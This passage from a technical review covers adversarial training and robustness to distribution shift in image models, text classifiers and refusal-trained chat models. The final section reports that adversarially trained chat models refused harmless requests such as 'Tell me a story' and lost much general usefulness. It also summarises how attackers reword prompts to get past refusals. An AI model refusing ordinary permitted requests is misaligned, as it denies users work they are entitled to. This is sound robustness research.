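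On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the first of two sets of videos, adversarially trained models had the average effective robustness of 6.7 points mentioned earlier, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s by an average of 8.5 points. On YTBB-Robust, the second set, the models' average effective robustness was 4.9 points, and adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s by an average of 0.7 points.

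Effective robustness to attacks correlated strongly with effective robustness on the two video test sets, at 0.84 for the first and 0.70 for the second. For fog, the correlations with the same two sets were about −0.6. Adversarially trained models resist small changes but do poorly in fog, so they may account for much of both patterns.

The chosen frames can also be used as an ordinary test set of video images, without searching for the worst neighbouring frame. On YTBB-Robust, ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks each had an effective robustness of 6.4 points, but most adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than the ordinarily trained one. Training on Gaussian noise gave a smaller effective robustness, 3.6 points, but raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and training on JPEG-compressed images raised accuracy by 6.3 points. These gains did not extend to the other natural shifts,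 and the trend line for YTBB-Robust is less reliable because the set's categories match ImageNet's poorly.

### Renditions and sketches

Artistic renditions are the clearest case of adversarial training improving raw accuracy under a natural shift. Taori and colleagues found that one attack-robust network scored 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-R than the network it was derived from. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points, the highest of any model trained without extra data. The network also had feature-denoising layers, which smooth its internal activations.

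The network with added denoising layers is one of three that did well on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. One of the three is listed as an adversarially trained baseline, apparently without these layers, so denoising probably doesn't fully explain the results. An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp also did well, with the best raw accuracy on renditions without extra data (57.8%) and an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

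Adversarial training at small budgets does not seem to have the same benefit. Kireev and colleagues took the ImageNet-100 networks trained with the budgets that worked best for common corruptions and tested them on renditions of classes in ImageNet-100. They also tested them on stylized images, in which an algorithm has replaced the original texture with the style of a painting and left the shapes largely intact.

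| Accuracy (%) | Clean images | Renditions | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.5 | 33.2 | 18.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.3 | 33.2 | 17.7 |
| RLAT | 86.5 | 33.1 | 17.7 |
| PAT | 71.5 | 34.6 | 17.7 |
| AugMix | 86.7 | 31.5 | 20.1 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 86.8 | 33.2 | 20.6 |
| Training on stylized images | 86.6 | 35.1 | 62.5 |
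| Stylized images and RLAT | 86.5 | 37.0 | 63.4 |

ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training and RLAT, each used alone, left accuracy on renditions unchanged. Combining RLAT with AugMix or with training on stylized images raised accuracy by nearly 2 points in each case. PAT did slightly better than ordinary training despite its far lower clean accuracy, but it used a larger network.

The two studies may disagree because they used different perturbation budgets. The three networks in Taori and colleagues' study have clean accuracies between 62% and 68%, compared with 78% for an ordinary ResNet-152. This suggests much stronger adversarial training than Kireev and colleagues used. If so, the best budget for renditions is larger than the best one for common corruptions. None of these studies varied the budget while holding the network and data fixed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

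### Whether less reliance on texture explains the gains

Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, which is missing from a pencil sketch or a bronze sculpture. Adversarial training makes a network less dependent on fine detail, so it could help with these images by forcing the network to use shape instead.

Kireev and colleagues' results give this explanation limited support. Training on stylized images, which makes texture nearly useless as a clue, raised accuracy on renditions by 1.9 points, so discouraging reliance on texture can help. But the gain was small given that accuracy on stylized images rose by 46 points. Adversarial training raised accuracy on stylized images by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, which might be too little to visibly affect accuracy on renditions.

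Accuracy on stylized images is also a poor predictor of accuracy on renditions. AugMix raised accuracy by 3.5 points on stylized images but lowered it by 1.7 points on renditions. Some difference between these networks other than their use of texture therefore affects their accuracy on renditions.

The results on sketches are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Sketches consist mostly of thin lines, which are fine detail, so a network that depends on coarse structure might be expected to handle them badly. Yet the strongly trained networks did well on them. Taori and colleagues leave open why resistance to attacks helps on renditions. A useful test would measure how much their three networks rely on shape and texture, and compare them with ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

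### Why an adversary can make the background more useful

ImageNet photographs contain clues besides texture. Boats usually appear on water, so a network can learn to use water as evidence for a boat. Water is then a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argue that adversarial training makes networks depend more on such features.

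Their theory uses linear regression. The output is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle+W,$$

where the input $X$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and $W$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The core features have nonzero weights in $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$. The spurious features have zero weight and are only correlated with the core ones, so they add nothing for someone who already knows the core features.

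Suppose an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm may change the input. For weights $\theta$, it can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. It pushes the prediction away from the right answer, so the squared error becomes

$$\left(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2.$$

Without an attack, the error $Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$ is normally distributed with variance

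$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2.$$

Its average absolute size is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Expanding the square and averaging gives the adversarial loss in closed form:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=(1-c_1^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2.$$

Training therefore has to balance accuracy, which requires a small $\sigma_\theta$, against keeping the weight norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ small. This norm is the Euclidean length of the weights for an ℓ2 attack, the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

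For example, suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature, and the prediction needs a weight of 1 on either feature or 1/2 on each. The table shows the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. In the last column, the spurious feature's values are three times as large, so a weight of 1/3 is enough.

| | Core feature only | Split equally | Larger spurious feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
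| ℓ1 attack | $\varepsilon$ | $0.50\varepsilon$ | $0.33\varepsilon$ |
| ℓ2 attack | $\varepsilon$ | $0.71\varepsilon$ | $0.33\varepsilon$ |
| ℓ∞ attack | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.33\varepsilon$ |

Splitting the weight between two features helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because the attacker has to divide its budget between them. Splitting doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change both features by the full amount. But if the spurious feature has a larger scale, a fixed change disturbs it proportionally less, so relying on it helps against ℓ∞ attacks too.

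Real spurious features are imperfect copies, so using them raises $\sigma_\theta$, and training puts weight on them only when the threat from the adversary is large enough. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights rose with the adversary's budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training. Under ℓ∞ training, it rose only after they multiplied the spurious features by a large enough constant.

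They then broke the correlations by adding random noise when generating the spurious features. Models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable to this change than models restricted to the core features, regardless of which had done better before.

The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits an object on a background better than an object whose colour is the spurious feature. It also assumes unlimited training data, in which case ordinary training ignores spurious features completely. Real networks, however, use backgrounds even without adversarial training. The theory can therefore explain why adversarial training would increase reliance on backgrounds, but not how much networks relied on them to begin with.

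### The test of twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 published, adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these networks with ordinarily trained versions of the same two architectures.

The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy was roughly constant across the networks. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy, so the ratio was lower after adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues argue that the results differ because corruptions damage both the object and the background, whereas ObjectNet removes the usual connection between them.

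Their ImageNet-C score covers noise, blur and digital corruptions but omits weather corruptions, including fog. This omission probably did not create the constant ratio, because Gavrikov and Keuper found much the same result with all 19 corruptions. But gains on some corruptions can offset losses on others in an average, so the ratio doesn't show that adversarial training affects every corruption equally.

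Some of the fall in the ResNet-50's ObjectNet ratio may be due to its lower clean accuracy, which Moayeri and colleagues' strongest ℓ2 training reduced from 75.8% to 56.1%. Taori and colleagues' trend lines are straight only after a rescaling based on the odds of a correct answer. If a shift cut those odds to a quarter for every network, a network with 76% clean accuracy would fall to 44% and keep 58% of its accuracy, while one with 56% would fall to 24% and keep only 43%. A weak network can therefore have a lower ratio without relying more on backgrounds.

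The difference between ObjectNet and corruptions is still informative, because weak ordinary networks also do badly on corruptions. In Taori and colleagues' results, AlexNet had 56.5% accuracy on clean images and 21.6% on corrupted ones, while a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 had 57.9% and 31.8%. Adversarial training thus gave far higher accuracy on corrupted images than clean accuracy would predict, but it seems to give no such advantage on ObjectNet. ObjectNet also changes the object's viewpoint and rotation, so we can't conclude from it that backgrounds are responsible.

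### Swapped backgrounds

Tests that change only the background are better suited to the question. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet objects into nine broad classes and pastes them onto new backgrounds. One version takes each background from another image of the same class, and a second takes it from an image of a random class. Both contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly reflects how much the network relies on the background matching the object.

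Changing from matching to random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. In percentage points, nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks.

The results were similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The expected background appears behind 95% of the birds in the training set but only half of those in the test set. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between expected and unexpected backgrounds than the matching ordinary network. The gaps on both datasets grew almost steadily with the budget, which suggests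 that the small budgets best for common corruptions do much less harm.

Adversarial training may widen the gaps by reducing a network's sensitivity to fine detail, as well as by increasing its reliance on backgrounds that an attacker cannot easily alter. Fine detail, such as the shape of a beak, helps to identify a bird. Without it, the features describing the bird are less informative, so the new final layer may use the background instead. The Waterbirds test does not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict larger gaps.

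Another test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured which did more harm. As the ℓ2 budget rose, sensitivity to the object fell relative to sensitivity to the surroundings, both in a 10-class task and in the full 1,000-class task. ℓ∞ training had this effect in the 10-class task but not consistently in the larger one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, many of them in similar settings, a smaller change is enough to make one background resemble another. Background features would then be smaller in scale, and their theory predicts that ℓ∞ training is less likely to make a model rely on such features.

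They also tested the reverse claim, that a spurious feature can protect an ordinary network. They usually raised the red values in CIFAR-10 images of five classes and the green values in the other five, then trained ResNet-18s without an adversary. Accuracy under attack was higher when the colour clue was more reliable, and the accuracy gap between the most and least reliable clues was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This makes sense because they shifted the colour by a quarter of the full brightness range, far more than an attack with the usual budget of 8/255 can undo. The protection depends on the colour still matching the class at test time.

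These results count against the view that adversarial examples exist simply because networks use spurious features. Some spurious features are easy to attack, while others are harder to attack than the object itself.

### Conditions under which ℓ∞ training reduces the reliance

In a few of the wider ResNet-50s that Moayeri and colleagues tested, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. In their theory, ℓ∞ training can ignore a spurious feature, but they acknowledge that the theory does not explain a reduction compared with ordinary training. Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) identify conditions that would produce such a reduction.

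They study a linear classifier with two classes and two groups of features. The core features always agree with the label, while the spurious ones agree with it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples. The test set is balanced, so there the spurious features are right only half the time. Each group has normally distributed noise, and its separability is

$$m_i=\mu_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i,$$

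where $\pm\mu_i$ are its two average values and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of its noise. A higher $m_i$ means that a classifier can more easily tell the two values apart.

Real adversarial training is hard to analyse because each update to the classifier changes the attack. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with two stages:

1. They train a classifier on clean data and use it to alter every training example once.
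2. They train a second classifier on the altered examples and test it on clean, balanced data.

The first classifier stays fixed, so the attack does too. An ℓ2 attack moves the features in proportion to the first classifier's weights, so it mostly changes the feature that classifier uses most. An ℓ∞ attack moves every feature by the same amount in the harmful direction.

Two examples, calculated from the paper's model but not taken from the paper, show how this affects the second classifier. Each group has one feature with noise variance 1, and the core feature has a mean of $\pm1$. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.14, following the paper's rule for matching the two norms. Each entry is the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature.

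| | Trained on clean data | After ℓ2 attack | After ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature right 75% of the time, averages $\pm1$ | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Spurious feature right 95% of the time, averages $\pm2$ | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.26 |

In the first example, the spurious feature is often wrong, so on average it provides only half as much evidence for the correct class as the core feature. The ℓ∞ attack takes the same amount from both features, which removes a larger share of the spurious evidence, so the second classifier relies on the spurious feature less. The ℓ2 attack has the opposite effect because it targets mainly the core feature. In the second example, the spurious feature is reliable and easy to read, so even the ℓ∞ attack removes a larger share of the core feature's evidence.

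Wang, Pan and Wang find that when the spurious correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is very strong, they help only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one; if the spurious feature is easier to separate, both kinds of perturbation can reduce accuracy. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' result for large-scale spurious features.

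Experiments on artificial data with two features matched the theory. Wang, Pan and Wang also ran normal adversarial training on the same data, with a new attack at every step, and found similar patterns. A few ℓ2 settings appeared to improve accuracy, but neighbouring settings did not, so they treat those improvements as noise.

All of this evidence comes from linear classifiers on synthetic data. Wang, Pan and Wang did not test photographs, partly because separability is hard to measure or control in real images. Their conditions might explain why the wider ResNet-50s relied less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training, but checking this would require estimating how easily those networks can separate objects and backgrounds.

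## Adversarial training of language models and inputs unlike the training data

Language models also receive inputs unlike their training data, such as text from another genre, misspelt words and requests in an unfamiliar style. Adversarial training has usually helped text classifiers a little on text from other sources, but chat models trained this way to refuse harmful requests have often become much less useful for ordinary ones.

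### How an adversary can alter text

An adversary that works on the text itself can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it could a pixel value, so it has to edit characters, swap words or paraphrase. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for the worst word swaps as a combinatorial problem. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $K^T$ possible texts of $T$ tokens. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is more than $10^{89}$. It is also hard to set an edit budget that preserves the correct label, since changing one word can turn a positive review into a negative one.

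Most methods therefore perturb numbers inside the model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can change gradually. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the training objective as

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(Z,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right],\qquad X=VZ.$$

Here $Z$ records which token is at each position, $V$ is the table of embeddings, and $X$ contains the embeddings of the whole text. The norm is the Euclidean length of the entire change. The objective is the same as Mądry and colleagues', with embeddings in place of pixels, so PGD works as before.

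Zhu and colleagues call this adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can also reach points that match no word, but this is true only if the budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words. With a small budget, the adversary may not be able to reach any real text except the original. Typing errors are even harder to cover, because a misspelling often makes the model split a word into different pieces, which can change the number of embeddings as well as their values.

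### Small perturbations in text classifiers

The early methods were designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. FreeLB takes several PGD steps, computes the gradient for the model's parameters at each one, and updates the model with the average. It raised the overall score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base, a pretrained text encoder, and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger encoder.

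Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for inconsistent predictions:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),f_\theta(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedded text, and $\ell_s$ measures how much the predictions on the original and perturbed embeddings differ. The budget is only 0.00001. SMART also limits how much the model's predictions change from one update to the next. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which uses a similar penalty and the same budget during pretraining, when the model learns to fill in missing words.

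Both methods improved accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its examples come from genres missing from the training data.

| Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Familiar genres | New genres |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| BERT-base with SMART | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| BERT-base, longer pretraining | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| BERT-base with ALUM | 85.8 | 86.1 |

The gains are slightly larger on new genres. Longer pretraining is the fairer baseline for ALUM because it took about as much time, and ALUM beats it by 0.8 points on familiar genres and 1.3 on new ones.

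ALUM also improved question answering on passages containing a distracting sentence. On one version of Adversarial SQuAD, which tests this, ALUM scored 60.4, compared with 54.0 for BERT-base and 56.2 for BERT-base with longer pretraining. The test set is fixed, so this result resembles robustness to a corruption more than to an attack designed for the model.

The adversarial part of a training method does not always account for its gains. On MNLI's familiar genres, SMART scored 84.8% without its adversarial penalty, losing most of its gain. But on RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 training examples, removing the penalty lowered SMART's score only from 71.2% to 70.8%, still well above BERT's 63.5%. More recently, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used FreeLB to make a classifier of logical arguments more robust to grammatical noise and irrelevant premises. A setup with FreeLB scored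 57.53, the same as one with a consistency loss that needs less compute, so the team left FreeLB out when training its larger model.

### Text from other domains

*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* tests embedding-level training more directly by fine-tuning BERT on one kind of text and evaluating it on another. The first four rows below give accuracy. The last four give the correlation, times 100, between the model's ratings of how similar two sentences are and the correct ratings.

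| Training text → test text | Ordinary | ℓ2 adversarial | ℓ∞ adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert film reviews → lay reviews | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Lay film reviews → expert reviews | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Telephone calls → letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Telephone calls → face-to-face talk | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Headlines → other news text | 62.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Other news text → headlines | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
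| Image captions → video captions | 89.5 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Video captions → image captions | 84.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 |

Most scores rose by 1 or 2 points, but both adversarially trained models did worse on the move from video captions to image captions. The paper emphasizes the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar text. With ℓ∞ training, that gap shrank here from 14.4 points to 13.5, but this was because the score on video captions fell even more than the score on image captions. Scoring image models by their plain drop in accuracy has the same weakness.

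The paper also proves that a model robust to small input changes does well on distributions close to the training distribution. The proof guarantees nothing about distant distributions, and letters are not obviously close to telephone calls.

### Robustness to typing errors and to other domains

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured accuracy on other test sets and on deliberately altered text. They changed the training data rather than training their text models adversarially, so their results show how the two kinds of robustness relate but not the effect of adversarial training. The models below are RoBERTa classifiers trained on SNLI, a dataset for the same task as MNLI.

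| Accuracy (%) | SNLI test | Other test sets | Swapped characters | Swapped synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.6 | 61.7 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Second dataset added | 87.8 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| Edited copies of sentences added | 87.2 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Easiest 90% of examples removed | 62.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 62.5 |

Adding edited sentences to the training data raised the score on synonyms but lowered it by 3.6 points on character swaps, which resemble typing errors. Some of that loss reflects a 2.4-point loss on the unaltered test. In question answering, the same kind of augmentation raised the score on character swaps slightly, from 60.3 to 60.9, so it does not always hurt.

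Filtering out the easy training examples gave the best result on other test sets and the worst on altered text. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly hurts robustness. But the model trained on the filtered data scores about the same on altered text as on the original SNLI test, so its low scores come more from a general loss of accuracy than from extra sensitivity to edits.

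The study's only min-max method, which was for handwritten digits, raised average accuracy on three other digit collections from 46.0% to 53.2%. A method that used random filters and no adversary reached 68.7%.

FreeLB, SMART and ALUM were tested on standard benchmarks and collections of difficult questions, not on systematic typing errors. Their gains on new genres don't show how they would handle misspellings.

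### Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests

From 2024 onwards, developers have used adversarial training on chat models more narrowly, to keep them refusing harmful requests when attackers reword the prompt. An early method, R2D2, was slow because it searched for adversarial strings of real tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed embeddings instead and cut the time for one weight update from 1,568 seconds to 3.2.

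Their method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective in a form equivalent to

$$\min_\theta\;\left\{-\alpha\,E_{(x,r,h)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-E_{(u,a)}\left[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\right]\right\},$$

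$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\;\log p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta).$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request with embeddings $e(x)$, $r$ is a refusal and $h$ is a harmful answer. The adversary searches for the change to $e(x)$ that makes $h$ most likely, and training then makes $r$ more likely and $h$ less likely. The second term trains the model normally on harmless requests $u$ with good answers $a$. The adversary never alters these ordinary inputs, unlike in adversarial training on images.

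Other methods perturb the model's internal activations, as RLAT does for images. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) removes a feature associated with refusal from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. Removing this feature approximates the worst-case change without a compute-intensive search.

CAT made models much harder to attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found no such gain when they fine-tuned one model with a related method but no adversary. Adversarial training can also make models much worse at ordinary tasks. Fu and Wang trained six models with a radius of 0.05 and tested them on general instructions from AlpacaEval. The table shows how often another language model preferred the six models' answers to those of an older reference model, and how often one standard attack succeeded.

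| | Answers preferred, before (%) | After CAT (%) | Attack success, before (%) | After CAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 84.6 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 74.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 18.0 |

The average preference rate fell from 83% to 47%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same data without the adversary, so it can't separate the adversary's effect from the effect of fine-tuning on refusals.

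Fu and Wang's own version adds a penalty that makes the embedding table's singular values (its scaling factors in different directions) more equal. This version raised Vicuna's preference rate from 36.7% to 65.1% and Mistral's from 15.8% to 29.1%, but lowered Llama-3.1's from 45.7% to 29.7%. The penalty may not explain the gains, because this version also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and changing the penalty's strength made little difference.

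*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that gives more weight to harder adversarial examples. WARDEN substantially reduces attack success, but the paper describes the resulting loss of usefulness as comparable to that of earlier methods.

### Harmless requests, phrasing and other languages

Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The model also answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely, though it refused them as commands. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to treat the command form as a sign of harm. The command form is a spurious feature, like the water behind a boat in image classification.

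To measure the problem, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful training data. Models trained with CAT refused substantially fewer of them than the R2D2 model did. Small changes to embeddings do not turn a command into a polite question, so more varied training requests may matter more here than larger perturbations.

Standard tests can miss this failure. Chat models normally receive messages wrapped in formatting markers, but widely used knowledge tests such as MMLU leave the markers out. A model can score well on these tests while refusing most requests in actual conversation.

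Evidence on other languages comes from training without a min-max adversary. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used safety examples built from templates in 44 languages and tested refusals of harmful requests in 60. Attacks succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often in the 16 languages missing from training. This may be because the same direction in a model's activations controls refusal across languages, as *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) suggests. If so, adversarial training in English could strengthen refusals in other languages, perhaps including unwanted refusals. Neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor Fu and Wang included other languages or typing errors in their main tests.

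### How the results compare with those on images

The effect of the budget looks broadly similar. SMART and ALUM used tiny budgets and improved ordinary accuracy, while the chat models were trained with much larger ones and became less useful. But their tasks and losses also differ, so a sweep within one method is better evidence. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the budget for Gemma-2B and found that larger budgets made the model more resistant to attack but lowered its MMLU scores. They did not report a peak at a small budget like the one for corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The budget sweep in *Improved OOD Generalization* covers only images, so it can't show whether text classifiers have such a peak on other domains.

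Zhu and colleagues note that adversarial training improves clean accuracy on text but often reduces it on images. ALUM's designers suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do, and that training on unlabelled text may help. A simpler possible explanation is that the perturbation budgets are small, since small budgets also reduce image models' clean accuracy only slightly.

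Adversarial training also helps text models on some shifts and hurts them on others, but no kind of shift hurts them as consistently as fog hurts image models. It helped when BERT was trained on image captions and tested on video captions, and hurt when the two were swapped, so the kind of shift alone can't explain the result. The refusal of harmless commands is more systematic, but the likely cause is the choice of training requests.

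Fu and Wang's theory contains a possible counterpart to the frequency explanation, although they do not present it as one. They study a simplified, linear transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. If all the matrices in their solution are diagonal and the embedding table is held fixed, adversarial training multiplies the model's response to direction $i$ of the embedding space by

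$$\frac{\gamma_i v_i}{\gamma_i v_i+c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of the embeddings in that direction, $c$ is the total variance of the inputs, and $\gamma_i$ is larger for inputs that vary more. Directions with little variation therefore shrink most, much as adversarially trained image models rely less on faint, fine detail. In images, those directions correspond to known spatial frequencies, so researchers can predict that these models will have trouble with fog. Fu and Wang's theory does not specify what the weak directions encode in real text, so it can't predict whether a model would lose accuracy on rare words, misspellings or an unfamiliar style.
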